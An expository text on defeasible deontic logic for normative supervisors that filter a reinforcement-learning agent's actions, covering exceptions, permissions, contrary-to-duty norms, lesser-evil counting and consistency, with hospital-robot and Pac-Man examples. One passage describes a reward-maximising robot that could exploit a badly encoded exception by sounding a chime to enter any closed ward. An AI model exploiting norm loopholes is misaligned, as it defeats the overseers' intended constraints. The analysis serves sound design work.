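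Versions of the logic differ when the conclusion to be restored is an obligation. Suppose the hospital has accepted the infection-control team's entry r3 > r2, so quarantine outranks an alarm. It then adds d1 > r3 to emphasise that an escort lifts the quarantine. Now suppose an alarm sounds in a quarantined ward while the robot has an escort. Rule r2 supports entering and beats r1, but r3 outranks r2, so something else must defeat r3.

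Antoniou and colleagues do not let a defeater counter an attacking rule, so the escort cancels the quarantine prohibition without restoring the alarm's obligation, and the robot may enter but need not. Under the conditions of Governatori and colleagues, and those in Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 paper, d1 counters r3, r2 counters r1, and the robot *must* enter. The proof conditions applied to the ward door so far agree with those of Antoniou and colleagues. A hospital that relies on nested exceptions would have to find out which conditions its theorem prover implements.

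### How an exception can reach too far

The hospital wrote d1 as an exception to r1, the ordinary closure, but d1 doesn't mention r1. The conclusion of d1 is "enter", so it opposes every rule that concludes "¬enter", including the quarantine rule r3.

If a ward is quarantined, there is no alarm, and the robot has an escort, we test whether entering is forbidden by checking the three clauses of the proof condition.

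1. Rules r1 and r3 are both applicable and forbid entering.
2. No stipulation or strict rule requires the robot to enter.
3. Two rules oppose the prohibition. Without an alarm, r2 is discarded. The defeater d1 is applicable, and neither r1 nor r3 outranks it.

The third clause fails, so −∂_O ¬enter holds. A staff escort has cancelled the quarantine, although d1 was intended only for routine closure.

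Adding r3 > d1 repairs this. In the same state, r3 is an applicable defeasible rule against entering and now outranks d1, so the third clause succeeds and the robot must stay out. The repair works in all the versions of the logic above, since each allows a stronger obligation rule to override a defeater. It also preserves the intended exception, because when there is an escort but no quarantine, r3 is discarded and d1 still blocks the ordinary closure.

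The repair does not affect the conflict between alarm and quarantine. If both hold and the robot has an escort, r3 now overrides d1, but r2 and r3 remain unranked, so entering is still neither obligatory nor forbidden in the hospital's original norm base.

The three encodings behave differently when escort and quarantine coincide. The table assumes no alarm and no entry ranking r3 above the exception.

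| How the exception is written | Escort only | Escort and quarantine | To add a second exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated condition in r1 | neither obligatory nor forbidden | forbidden | rewrite r1 |
| Stronger opposing rule r5 | obligatory | neither | add a rule and a ranking |
| Defeater d1 | neither; prohibition blocked | neither; both prohibitions blocked | add a defeater |

Only the negated condition limits the exception to r1. The opposing rule r5, like d1, blocks the quarantine prohibition as well as r1, because no rule defeats it.

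The best choice therefore depends on how many prohibitions the exception should lift. If ten rules forbid entering and an escort should lift all of them, one defeater is enough, whereas negated conditions would require ten edits. If the escort should lift only one, the other nine must be ranked above the defeater.

Leaving two conflicting rules unranked also has a different effect when one of them is a defeater. Two unranked defeasible rules block each other, so neither conclusion follows. A defeater blocks an unranked defeasible prohibition in the same way, but blocking the prohibition is all the defeater is meant to do. If the author forgets to rank the two, the exception therefore takes effect.

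Legislators sometimes want a permission to block later prohibitions. Governatori and colleagues note that an explicit permission can serve this purpose even where no prohibition exists yet. An incompatible prohibition added later has no force unless it outranks the permission. This is a hazard for the hospital. If the infection-control team wrote r3 some years after the escort rule d1, which they might never have seen, d1 would cancel r3 whenever an escort was present.

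A more precise defeater is possible if the norm base gives the closure a name. The hospital could replace r1 and d1 with three rules:

- ⇒_C closure-applies
- closure-applies ⇒_O ¬enter
- escort ⇝_C ¬closure-applies

An escort now blocks "closure-applies", and with it the ordinary ban, but does not affect r3, which does not depend on the closure. This is closer to what argumentation theorists call an undercutter, which attacks one inference and not its conclusion. Governatori and colleagues describe defeaters as a natural way to implement undercutters, but an ordinary defeater such as d1 opposes every derivation of the same prohibition. The precise version needs one more rule and an extra concept that someone has to explain to the people who maintain the norm base.

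### Is a blocked prohibition a permission?

An escorted robot may enter a closed ward because d1 blocks the prohibition. This looks like strong permission, since a rule expressly mentions the case. Whether it is strong permission in the logic depends on how one derives permissions.

Governatori and colleagues introduce a separate kind of rule for this purpose, written ⇒_P, whose conclusion is a permission, P(p). A permissive version of the escort rule would be escort ⇒_P enter. Their tag +∂_P p means that the theory proves a strong permission for p. Apart from permissions that somebody has simply stipulated, it holds under three conditions:

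1. Nobody has stipulated that ¬p is obligatory or that p is not permitted.
2. At least one permissive rule for p is applicable.
3. For every applicable obligation rule against p, some applicable rule for p ranks above it.

The third condition does not cover other permissions, so the theory can permit both entering and staying out. It also requires a ranking, which blocking a prohibition does not. With escort ⇒_P enter and no ranking, r1 cannot prove its prohibition because no rule defeats the permissive rule. But the permissive rule cannot prove P(enter) either, because it does not outrank r1, so entering is only weakly permitted. To obtain the strong permission, the hospital needs another entry that ranks the permissive rule above r1. Their version of the Australian credit act includes such an entry.

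Defeaters can play the same role. Governatori and colleagues define this in two ways, either adding defeaters to the rules that can prove a permission or making them the only such rules. Both definitions leave the conditions for +∂_P unchanged, so d1 would still need to outrank r1 for P(enter) to follow. In Neufeld and colleagues' abstract example, however, an applicable defeater with no ranking makes the act "(strongly) permitted". On their reading, d1 alone is a permission, while under Governatori and colleagues' conditions it only removes a prohibition.

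If a supervisor looks only for prohibitions, the difference doesn't affect whether the robot may enter, but it matters when another rule uses the permission as a premise. Suppose the hospital writes P(enter) ⇒_O disinfect, so that a robot with permission to enter a ward must first disinfect its wheels. In Governatori and colleagues' logic, weak permission does not trigger this rule. If it did, the robot would have to disinfect its wheels at every door that the norm base doesn't mention. They also describe a looser variant, in which weak permission does trigger such rules, for readers who find the strict version too limiting.

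In a consistent theory, an obligation always implies weak permission, but under the strict version it does not imply strong permission. When the alarm sounds, r2 obliges the robot to enter, but no permissive rule applies, so the supervisor cannot prove P(enter) and the disinfection rule does not apply. The hospital would need a second version of the rule with O(enter) as its premise instead.

Permissive rules, unlike defeaters, can also list permissions in order of preference. Governatori and colleagues write such a list as a ⊙ b, and the logic derives permission for b only after refuting permission for a. Their example is the United States Copyright Act, which allows the owner of an infringed work to choose statutory damages instead of actual damages and profits. They read this as a default entitlement to actual damages, with statutory damages as the second option.

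Legal theorists disagree about whether there are two kinds of permission. According to Governatori and colleagues, Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio regarded legal permissions as exceptions to obligations, while Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that norms give permission in only one sense. On the latter view, "weak" and "strong" describe only how a permission arises within a system of norms. A supervisor's filter fits this view well because it treats weak and strong permissions alike. Someone reading the log may still want to know whether anybody considered the case of an escorted robot or whether it was permitted only because no rule forbade it.

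### Exceptions are not contrary-to-duty obligations

Some norms look like exceptions because they describe what to do in a case that another norm forbids. The standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984, often called the gentle-murder paradox. Neufeld states it in three sentences:

1. You ought not to murder.
2. If you murder, you ought to murder gently.
3. You murder.

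If you murder someone, the sensible conclusion is that you ought to do it gently, and that you still ought not to have done it. The obligation to murder gently is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it comes into force when the obligation not to murder has been violated.

Standard deontic logic cannot consistently hold both obligations. Murdering gently implies murdering, so an obligation to murder gently yields an obligation to murder, which contradicts the obligation not to murder. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this because obligations do not automatically extend to everything their content implies. One can write the two norms as ⇒_O ¬murder and murder ⇒_O gentle, and add "murder" as a fact. The rules do not conflict, so both obligations follow. The fact "murder" does not cancel O(¬murder), and the two together constitute a violation.

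The difficulty can return if an author adds the missing link by hand, with O(gentle) ⇒_O murder. Once the murder has happened, this rule applies and opposes the original prohibition. Without a ranking between the two, the theory then no longer proves that murder is forbidden. Neufeld and colleagues use links of this form in one Pac-Man norm base and rank them above the prohibition, but for the special purpose of comparing the available actions when each of them violates a norm.

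An author who mistook the second sentence for an exception might write the defeater gentle ⇝_O murder, which cancels the prohibition when the murder is gentle. A gentle murder would then violate nothing, and any other murder would count as one violation. With the contrary-to-duty rule, a gentle murder counts as one violation and any other murder as two. A gentle murder is better than any other murder under both versions, but it is worse than not murdering only under the contrary-to-duty rule.

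This matters a great deal for an agent that maximises reward. Suppose a hospital requires a robot that enters a closed ward anyway to have its warning chime on. If the hospital writes this rule as an exception, chime ⇝_O enter, the robot can enter any closed ward by switching on its chime. The supervisor would allow this, and the policy would choose to enter whenever entering had the highest Q-value.

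In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) discuss a puzzle that contains both a contrary-to-duty norm and an exception. A cottage must not have a fence. The contrary-to-duty norm is that if it has one, the fence must be white. The exception is that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. They argue that reading the contrary-to-duty norm as "there may be a fence if it is white" would weaken the original ban, because a white fence improves the situation but remains undesirable.

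They also point out that a fence by the sea need not be white, since it violates nothing. A straightforward translation into defeasible deontic logic gets this wrong:

- ⇒_O ¬fence
- fence ⇒_O white
- sea ⇝_O fence

When a cottage by the sea has a fence, the defeater lifts the ban on fences, but the second rule, fence ⇒_O white, still applies because its only premise is true. The owner must then paint the fence white even though it breaks no ban. Adding the ban as a premise fixes this and gives O(¬fence), fence ⇒_O white. By the sea, the theory cannot prove O(¬fence), so the rule does not apply. The hospital's chime rule needs the same form, O(¬enter), enter ⇒_O chime, or every escorted robot that enters will have to sound its chime.

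A past violation can trigger an exception. In one of Neufeld and colleagues' norm bases, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, a defeater lifts the ban for the rest of the game, so only eating the first ghost is a violation. A contrary-to-duty obligation would have kept the ban in force and specified how Pac-Man should behave when breaking it.

Neufeld further distinguishes contrary-to-duty obligations that compensate for a violation from those that only make it less bad. Governatori and colleagues give an example of compensation. A customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or failing that 10%. If a contract lawyer writes three separate rules, a customer who pays late with 10% interest has violated the first two, although the contract provides for exactly this outcome. Governatori and colleagues therefore combine the duties in one rule, using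 the symbol ⊗ for "failing that":

invoice ⇒_O pay-in-7-days ⊗ pay-5%-interest ⊗ pay-10%-interest

A customer who breaks the earlier duties but fulfils the last one has complied with the rule, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. The same notation would be a poor choice for murder or the closed ward, because it would treat killing gently or sounding a chime as full compensation for breaking the first duty. An agent that didn't mind the lower degree of compliance could then break that duty as often as it liked.

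## From derived obligations to allowed actions, and the choice when every action violates a norm

The theorem prover outputs a list of tagged statements such as +∂_O ¬enter, but the policy needs a list of actions. Converting the statements into actions is easy when a norm refers to an action the robot can take. It is harder when the norm refers to something abstract, such as "negotiate", and it requires a value judgement when every available action violates some norm.

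### The filter

Once SPINdle has run on the current state's facts and rules, an algorithm that Neufeld and colleagues call ParseCompliant produces the list of allowed actions:

1. If SPINdle does not return a full set of conclusions, return an empty list.
2. Ignore every conclusion that does not concern an action available in this state.
3. If one of the actions is obligatory, return only that action.
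4. Otherwise, delete the forbidden actions and return the rest.

At the ward door with no labels present, SPINdle derives +∂_O ¬enter and no obligation to wait or to take the detour. ParseCompliant deletes "enter", and the policy chooses between the other two actions. When the alarm sounds, step 3 returns only "enter", so the Q-values do not affect the choice.

If the list is empty, the supervisor runs a second algorithm, LesserEvil, to find the least bad actions. Because of step 1, the list can be empty either when every action is forbidden or when the norm base is faulty. Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2021 that if a faulty norm base supported both an obligation to enter and a prohibition on entering, SPINdle would return neither. In both cases the policy receives a list of lesser evils, so somebody has to read the log to find out which problem occurred.

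Rule r2 obliges the robot to enter during an alarm, but it does not forbid waiting. The supervisor therefore adds non-concurrence rules, which encode that the agent can take only one action at a time. At the ward door, two of them are O(enter) ⇒_O ¬wait and O(enter) ⇒_O ¬detour. Three actions need six such rules, and n actions need n(n − 1). Neufeld points out that these rules make step 3 unnecessary, because an obligation to enter also forbids the other actions, which step 4 then deletes.

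### Strategy rules

Pac-Man can move north, south, east or west, or stop. The norm "do not eat ghosts" does not refer to any of these actions, so the filter cannot delete any of them until the supervisor derives a prohibition on a particular move. The supervisor cannot derive one from an ordinary constitutive rule, such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is in range", because that rule applies only if "north" is a fact, and Pac-Man has not moved yet.

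The early versions of the supervisor therefore rewrote such definitions as "strategy rules", in which one prohibition triggers another:

scared, north-range, O(¬eat) ⇒_O ¬north

The ghosts move too, so "north-range" holds whenever a ghost is within one step of the cell that Pac-Man would enter. Pac-Man therefore avoids any move that might lead to eating a ghost, even if the ghost would have moved away.

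Strategy rules work for prohibitions because complying with a prohibition means avoiding every action that would break it. If eating is prohibited and three moves would each count as eating, the supervisor has to forbid all three. But any one action that fulfils an obligation is enough to comply with it.

Neufeld shows what goes wrong with the travelling merchant, who must negotiate when bandits attack him in a dangerous area. Handing over his goods, the action "unload", counts as negotiating. In a variant invented to expose the problem, so does singing. Translating both definitions as strategy rules gives:

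- O(negotiate), attacked ⇒_O unload
- O(negotiate) ⇒_O sing

Both rules apply, so one supports an obligation to unload and the other an obligation to sing. By non-concurrence, each obligation forbids the other action. The theory now contains a conflict, although either action would satisfy the norm. Removing the non-concurrence rules would remove the conflict, but without them the theory could not derive that the merchant must not fight. A correct translation would be O(unload ∨ sing), which cannot be written because the language has no "or".

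### What counts as a violation

Neufeld's solution in 2024 was to test each action separately. For every available action, the supervisor builds a theory whose facts are the state's labels plus the statement that the agent performs this action. The action violates the norm base if some literal *lit* in the theory meets two conditions:

+∂_O lit and −∂_C lit

In words, *lit* is obligatory, and the theory cannot show that it holds. An action is compliant if no literal meets both conditions.

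Definitions can now keep their natural form, as in `unload, attacked →_C negotiate` and `sing →_C negotiate`. If the merchant sings or unloads, `negotiate` follows, so he has met the obligation. If he fights, no rule establishes `negotiate`, so `−∂_C negotiate` holds and he has violated the norm. The non-concurrence rules also become statements of fact, such as `sing →_C ¬fight`.

The second condition requires only a failure to prove *lit*, not a proof of its negation. This matters for omissions, because fighting does not prove "¬negotiate". If the definition required that proof, the merchant could fight without violating anything.

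The same leniency about proof causes a problem for prohibitions on abstract concepts. In another of Neufeld's examples, breaking the law is forbidden and jaywalking counts as breaking the law. If a pedestrian stands still, neither rule establishes "¬break-law", so the definition counts standing still as a violation. It does the same for every other action, so the prohibition fails to distinguish jaywalking from anything else. The norm base needs a default, ⇒_C ¬break-law, which holds unless the chosen action overturns it. Neufeld's dissertation includes a similar default in a norm base for a merchant, who counts as environmentally friendly unless he does something harmful.

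The definition also covers only the current state and the action taken in it. The merchant's norm base forbids being in a dangerous area. Unless another rule counts stepping into such an area as being in one, the supervisor detects the violation only after the merchant has arrived.

### Overridden norms do not count

When r2 defeats r1 during an alarm, SPINdle does not derive O(¬enter), so the first condition fails and entering is not a violation. Entering with an escort is not a violation either, because d1 blocks the prohibition. The supervisor therefore counts no violations of a norm while something overrides it.

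One could instead keep a trace of the overridden obligation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norm-following agents, describes a "prima facie" reading of the case in which p is obligatory but a permission allows the agent to leave p undone. On that reading, leaving p undone still counts as one violation, while bringing it about counts as none. This may be closer to how people feel about a duty they had good reason to set aside, but it would suit the supervisor badly. An escorted robot would incur one violation for entering and none for waiting, so the filter would delete "enter", and the exception would have no effect unless every other action was at least as bad.

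Norms that block each other also drop out of the violation count. During an alarm in a quarantined ward, where r2 and r3 are unranked, entering, waiting and taking the detour all have zero violations. If entering also broke a rule about noise at night, the robot would stay out because of that rule alone, even though the hospital's two norms about this door are far more important.

### Conflict and deadlock

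Suppose the hospital adds a rule for visitors who stand in the doorway:

- **r7:** visitor ⇒_O wait. If a visitor is in the way, wait.

The table gives the number of violations for each action under the 2024 definition, using the hospital's original rules and r7.

| Labels that hold | Obligations derived | Enter | Wait | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | O(¬enter) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| alarm | O(enter) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
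| alarm, quarantine | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| visitor | O(¬enter), O(wait) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| alarm, visitor | O(enter), O(wait) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An alarm in a closed ward causes a conflict between rules r1 and r2, which have opposite conclusions. The superiority relation resolves it, so the robot can comply fully. An alarm and a quarantine together cause another conflict, which the relation does not resolve, but the robot can still comply because no obligation results.

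When there is an alarm and a visitor is in the doorway, SPINdle derives obligations both to enter and to wait. It can derive both because "enter" and "wait" are not opposites, so the theory is consistent. But the robot cannot do both, so every action violates a norm, which is called normative deadlock. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car on a one-way road that leads to a private road it may not use. The car can drive on or reverse, and both are illegal.

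The hospital might reasonably decide that a visitor in the doorway matters more than an alarm, and add r7 > r2. This priority has no effect because the two rules' conclusions are not opposites. Entering and waiting remain tied at one violation each, so the supervisor returns both actions, and the robot enters because entering has the higher Q-value.

In the earlier version of the supervisor, the non-concurrence rules turn this deadlock into a direct conflict. An obligation to wait counts against entering and an obligation to enter counts against waiting, so proving either one requires refuting the other. Under the logic's proof conditions, neither statement receives a plus or a minus tag, and ParseCompliant returns an empty list at step 1. The hospital could resolve this circular dependency by ranking r7 above the rule O(enter) ⇒_O ¬wait. But that ranking would put the visitor above every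 reason for entering, whichever rule produced it, and the hospital would have to rank a rule that the program generated. Neufeld lists indirect dilemmas like this among the problems that the superiority relation cannot solve.

### Two ways of choosing the lesser evil

In a deadlock, every action fails a yes-or-no test of compliance, so the test can't distinguish between them. Neufeld suggests in his dissertation that one might then choose an action that violates the fewest norms. The 2021 and 2024 versions of the supervisor both use counts, but of different things.

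In a second hospital example, the robot is in a narrow corridor at night and can only wait or take a detour. A resuscitation team is coming towards it, and the floor along the detour is wet. Three norms apply: do not block the team, make no noise at night, and leave no tracks on a wet floor. Waiting would block the team. The detour would make noise and leave tracks.

The 2021 version needs three prohibitions and a strategy rule for each, which makes six rules. The strategy rules are:

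- O(¬block) ⇒_O ¬wait
- O(¬noise) ⇒_O ¬detour
- O(¬tracks) ⇒_O ¬detour

All three prohibitions are in force, so ParseCompliant deletes both actions. LesserEvil then supposes that each action in turn is obligatory. It adds O(wait) to the facts, runs SPINdle again, and ignores the conclusions. It reads SPINdle's log instead, which classifies every rule as applied, defeated or discarded, and computes

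score = #applied − #defeated

The supposed obligation to wait defeats the one rule that forbids waiting and leaves the other five in place, so waiting scores 5 − 1 = 4. An obligation to take the detour defeats two rules and leaves four, so the detour scores 4 − 2 = 2. The non-concurrence rules add one applied rule to each side and do not change the difference. LesserEvil returns the action with the highest score, here waiting. If several actions tie, it returns all of them and the policy chooses among them.

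For each action, the 2024 version, ViolationCount, counts the literals of the theory that are obligatory but not shown to hold. With a default for each of the three abstract concepts, waiting has a count of 1 because it violates ¬block, and the detour has a count of 2 because it violates ¬noise and ¬tracks. The supervisor returns the actions with the lowest count, so it again returns waiting.

Counting violations works best when a duty arises from another violation. Once bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, every action has at least one violation, because the forbidden label already holds. Fighting has two, because it also breaks the duty to negotiate. Unloading and singing have one each, so the supervisor correctly returns those two.

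### The case for counting

Neufeld and colleagues took their criterion from Mīmāṃsā, an ancient Indian school of philosophy that worked out how to interpret the commands in the sacred Vedas. Kumārila, a seventh-century Mīmāṃsā author, discussed an "economy principle" for commands that might conflict, which is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Neufeld and colleagues applied the same idea to actions.

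Counting is also fast. Comparing all the options takes one linear-time run of SPINdle per action, and Pac-Man never has more than five actions. On the group's laptop, an ordinary run took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and a full evaluation of the options in a deadlock took 45.6 milliseconds. The earlier supervisor runs the full evaluation only in a deadlock. Under the 2024 definition, the action is one of the facts, so a supervisor that filters actions at run time has to run the prover once per action in every state, unless somebody has computed the counts in advance.

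Another advantage is that nobody has to assign a number to how serious each norm is. Neufeld makes this point about penalties during training, arguing that if they vary in size, somebody has to find values that produce the right behaviour, and that the penalties' effects are hard to predict in a complex norm base.

The argument is convincing for Pac-Man. Most of his deadlocks occur when scared ghosts block both ways out of a passage, and eating the blue ghost is no worse than eating the orange one. But counting violations makes sense when the norms have roughly equal weight, and nothing in the hospital's norm base suggests that they do.

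### One grave violation against two trivial ones

In the corridor, both versions of the supervisor make the robot block a resuscitation team to keep the ward quiet and the floor clean. The policy cannot correct this, because the filter passes only "wait". If the Q-value of the detour is 6 and that of waiting is 5, for example, the robot would have moved aside without a supervisor.

The result also depends on how the norms are worded. Suppose the hospital's safety office splits the first norm into two: do not block the team, and keep the emergency route clear. The hospital wants the same thing as before, but waiting now violates two norms, the same number as the detour. The supervisor returns both actions, and the policy takes the detour. The 2021 score also becomes a tie, since there are now eight rules and each action scores 6 − 2 = 4.

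This lets the people who write a norm base influence the choice, perhaps without knowing it. A department that writes detailed rules gets more weight in a deadlock than one that writes a single general rule. Merging "no noise" and "no tracks" into "cause no disturbance" would also have produced the tie.

The two measures differ when several rules forbid the same thing. At the ward door, r1 and r3 both forbid entering. A quarantine makes entering worse under the 2021 score, because supposing an obligation to enter then defeats two rules instead of one. It makes no difference under the 2024 count, since ¬enter is one literal however many rules support it. Accidentally duplicated rules therefore don't change the 2024 count, but it also treats entering a quarantined ward as no worse than entering a closed one.

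### Rankings have almost no effect on the count

Ranking the norm about the resuscitation team above the other two would not solve the corridor problem, though an author who foresaw the problem would probably try it. The three norms do not have opposite conclusions, so the new entries in the superiority relation would have no effect, just like r7 > r2. The relation helps determine which obligations SPINdle derives. ViolationCount then adds one for each violated literal, whatever the rank of the rule behind it.

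In the 2021 score, a ranking can also affect which rules the log lists as defeated. Neufeld and colleagues rely on this in a norm base where Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but must stand still if he does eat one. They add rules by which an obligation to move towards a scared ghost supports an obligation to eat it, and rank these rules above the ban on eating ghosts. If the supervisor assumes that Pac-Man must go west, the ban is defeated, and going west also breaks the rule about standing still. If it assumes that he must stop, only the ban is defeated, so it recommends stopping. The ranking serves to make a violation show up in the log and does not reflect how serious the violation is.

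The hospital does have a remedy within the logic, which is to write exceptions for the minor norms:

- team ⇝_O noise
- team ⇝_O tracks

When a team approaches, these defeaters block the bans on noise and tracks. The detour then violates no norms, which ends the deadlock, and the robot moves aside. But someone has to anticipate the case, and the exceptions apply whenever a team is near, so even a robot that could have cleared the corridor quietly is allowed to make any amount of noise.

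Neufeld proposes weighted violations as future work, and his former co-author Agata Ciabattoni has since taken up the idea. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight and has the agent minimise the total weight of the norms it violates. If blocking the team weighs 10 and the other two violations weigh 1 each, the total is 10 for waiting and 2 for the detour. Splitting the first norm does no harm if its weight is divided as well. The logic also allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden, so both sides of a dilemma can count towards the total. However, the hospital would have to justify its weights, and eleven trivial violations of weight 1 each would still outweigh blocking the team.

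Ordering violations by gravity would avoid that last result, because one grave violation would then outweigh any number of minor ones. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes earlier work that labelled each violation with the number of the violated norm and discussed how to order violations when every option leads to one. ViolationCount would need little change to support such an ordering, because it already identifies every violated literal before returning only the total.

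## What the consistency guarantee covers

Filtering actions and counting violations work only if the supervisor never derives both an obligation and its exact opposite. If the theory for some state proved both O(enter) and O(¬enter), the robot would violate a norm whether it entered or not, and the fault would lie in the norm base, not in the situation. Testers cannot run a robot through every combination of labels to find such a state, but a theorem makes most of that testing unnecessary if the norm base meets two conditions.

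### The theorem and its proof

Governatori and colleagues prove that a theory never yields both +∂_O p and +∂_O ¬p if its superiority relation is acyclic and its facts contain no clashing stipulations, such as O(p) alongside O(¬p). They leave strict rules out of their version for simplicity. Neufeld and colleagues restate the conditions for the full language:

- The superiority relation has no cycles.
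- The facts and strict rules do not prove both O(p) and O(¬p) on their own.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a theory meets both conditions and still proves both obligations.

1. The two obligations cannot both be definite, because the second condition excludes that. If only O(p) were definite, clause 2 of the proof condition would block any defeasible proof of O(¬p), and vice versa. So both proofs must go through the comparison of opposing rules.
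2. The proof of O(p) needs an applicable rule for p. Call it a₁.
3. The proof of O(¬p) has to answer a₁. Since a₁ is applicable, the only possible answer is a stronger applicable rule for ¬p. Call it b₁, so that b₁ > a₁.
4. The proof of O(p) has to answer b₁ in the same way, which requires an applicable rule a₂ with a₂ > b₁.
5. The chain … > a₂ > b₁ > a₁ can never stop. But the norm base has finitely many rules, so some rule must eventually appear a second time. The stretch between its two appearances is a cycle, which the first condition excludes.

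Step 3 assumes that no rule is both applicable and discarded. Governatori and colleagues ensure this by defining each minus tag as the exact negation of the corresponding plus tag.

The loop r1 > r4 > r3 > r2 > r1, which made entering the ward both obligatory and forbidden, is a cycle of this kind.

Governatori and colleagues also show that a theory under these conditions cannot prove O(p) together with a strong permission for ¬p. The argument applies to factual conclusions too, so defeasible definitions cannot classify a ward as both quarantined and not quarantined.

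Labels affect which rules are applicable, but the proof holds for any set of applicable rules and so does not use labels. The hospital's original norm base has three defeasible rules, one defeater and a single ranking, so it cannot contain a cycle or a strict contradiction. This makes it consistent in all eight kinds of state at the door, including the four its authors did not have in mind. The guarantee would still hold if the hospital installed thirty more sensors and wrote fifty more defeasible rules about them, provided the rankings stayed acyclic, and nobody would need to list the new states.

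The consistency guarantee is a useful but narrow advantage for an agent that encounters unforeseen situations. During an alarm in a quarantined ward, the theorem ensures only that the robot does not receive contradictory instructions about the door, and the robot actually receives no instructions about it.

### Strict rules that meet for the first time

Suppose the hospital considers both alarms and quarantines too important for exceptions, and makes both rules strict:

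- alarm →_O enter
- quarantine →_O ¬enter

Each rule works on its own, so the hospital could test the robot for years in states with only an alarm or only a quarantine and never find a problem. When both occur, the theory proves both +Δ_O enter and +Δ_O ¬enter. Ranking the rules does not help, because opposing rules cannot block a definite proof.

The choice of arrow determines whether an overlooked combination leaves the robot without instructions or gives it contradictory ones. Neufeld and colleagues made Pac-Man's ban on eating ghosts defeasible in case they later wanted to add conflicting norms.

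A strict rule on only one side of a conflict is safe, because clause 2 gives it priority. An author can therefore keep some absolute prohibitions, as long as no strict rule or stipulated obligation requires what they forbid.

Neufeld's 2023 dissertation defines consistency more weakly, requiring only an acyclic ranking and facts that do not clash. Its language includes strict regulative rules, so the two strict hospital rules are a counterexample to any guarantee based on that definition. Their ranking is empty and the facts "alarm" and "quarantine" are compatible, yet the theory proves both obligations. The guarantee should therefore rest on the 2022 wording, which includes a condition on strict rules.

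Strict definitions are common and can clash in the same way. In the 2024 version of the supervisor, Neufeld translates every constitutive norm as a strict rule. Suppose a red notice on the door counts as a quarantine and a green notice counts as the absence of one. If a nurse hangs up the green notice without taking down the red one, the theory proves both "quarantine" and "¬quarantine".

Making these two definitions defeasible would remove the contradiction, but the robot would not necessarily be safer. Neither notice would prevail, so the theory could not prove "quarantine", and the supervisor would discard r3. In an alarm, r2 would then require the robot to enter a ward that might still be infectious. With the strict definitions, r3 applies and at least blocks the obligation to enter. It would be better to make the definitions defeasible and rank the red notice above the green one.

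Unlike in standard deontic logic, even a proved contradiction about the door affects only the rules that depend on the disputed obligations.

### Contradictory facts

The supervisor's translator prevents a broken alarm sensor from putting both "alarm" and "¬alarm" in the theory, because "alarm" is either in the state's list of labels or missing from it. The broken sensor produces a false fact instead. The theory remains consistent, but the robot follows the norms for the wrong situation.

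Contradictory obligations become possible again if a translator accepts facts from several sources without reconciling them. Suppose a ceiling sensor reports "alarm", the ward's control panel reports "¬alarm", and both become facts. Under Governatori and colleagues' proof conditions, this clash alone does not produce contradictory obligations. Defeasible rules for both situations apply, and the logic compares them as usual. But two strict rules whose conditions seemed mutually exclusive, such as alarm →_O enter and ¬alarm →_O ¬enter, can now apply together.

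Contradictory facts also cause problems for Governatori and colleagues' algorithm, because it simplifies the rules one fact at a time. If it handles "alarm" first, it keeps r2 and removes any rules for quiet wards. If it handles "¬alarm" first, it removes r2. The robot's obligations then depend on which of the two sensor reports the program reads first.

Direct commands can break the second condition more simply. If the hospital's software stores a nurse's instruction as the fact O(enter) and a porter's as the fact O(¬enter), both obligations hold, and ranking the speakers can't resolve the conflict. If the software instead stored each command as a label that triggers a defeasible rule, the hospital could rank nurses above porters. Without a ranking, the two commands would block each other.

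### Cycles that arrive later

A norm base that starts out acyclic can acquire a cycle when someone edits it. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) covers changing the rankings while leaving the rules alone. For the guarantee, one test on each new entry is enough. Before accepting x > y, a program checks whether the existing entries already lead from y down to x. If the list contains r4 > r3, r3 > r2 and r2 > r1, the program must reject r1 > r4, because the entries already lead from r4 down to r1.

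Without this test, a cycle can go unnoticed for a long time. The loop at the ward door causes no contradiction until all four of its rules apply at once.

Published definitions of a defeasible theory differ on whether they exclude cycles. Madalińska-Bugaj and Łukaszewicz (2003), in *Formalizing Defeasible Logic in CAKE*, require acyclicity in their definition. Governatori and colleagues expressly place no restriction on the superiority relation, so a cyclic list still counts as a theory, but their theorem does not apply to it. Software that follows the second definition needs its own check for cycles.

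Rankings that a program computes while the robot is running are riskier, because nobody reads them before they take effect. Even a sensible ranking principle can produce a cycle. Suppose the supervisor ranks rules by their authors' authority and prefers the later rule when neither author has authority over the other. In the hospital, neither the administrative side nor the medical side can overrule the other.

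| Rule | Author | Year |
|---|---|---|
| r1, forbids entering | ward manager (administrative) | 2024 |
| r2, requires entering | operations director (administrative) | 2025 |
| r3, forbids entering | infection-control team (medical) | 2026 |
| r4, requires entering | medical director (medical) | 2023 |

Authority gives r2 > r1 and r4 > r3, since each director can overrule the staff below. For pairs that cross from one side to the other, dates give r3 > r2 and r1 > r4. The result is the same loop of four rules, although the program applied its principle correctly every time. Giving each rule a single score would avoid such loops. Otherwise, the supervisor has to repeat the cycle check whenever it recomputes the rankings.

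### When a theory proves both

Neufeld and colleagues remark that if a theory proves both an obligation and its opposite, one can assume that it is inconsistent and that no defeasible mechanism has resolved the conflict. By the theorem, both obligations can follow only from clashing stipulations or strict rules, or from a cycle in which the rankings themselves produce the contradiction. The hospital therefore won't get both obligations just because it forgets to rank r2 against r3.

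Even then, according to Neufeld and colleagues, SPINdle would return neither obligation. Governatori and colleagues' algorithm suggests how a cycle could cause this. It records an obligation only after finding an applicable rule for it that no opposing rule outranks. In the loop of four, each rule is outranked by an opposing rule, so the algorithm assigns no tag to either "enter" or "¬enter".

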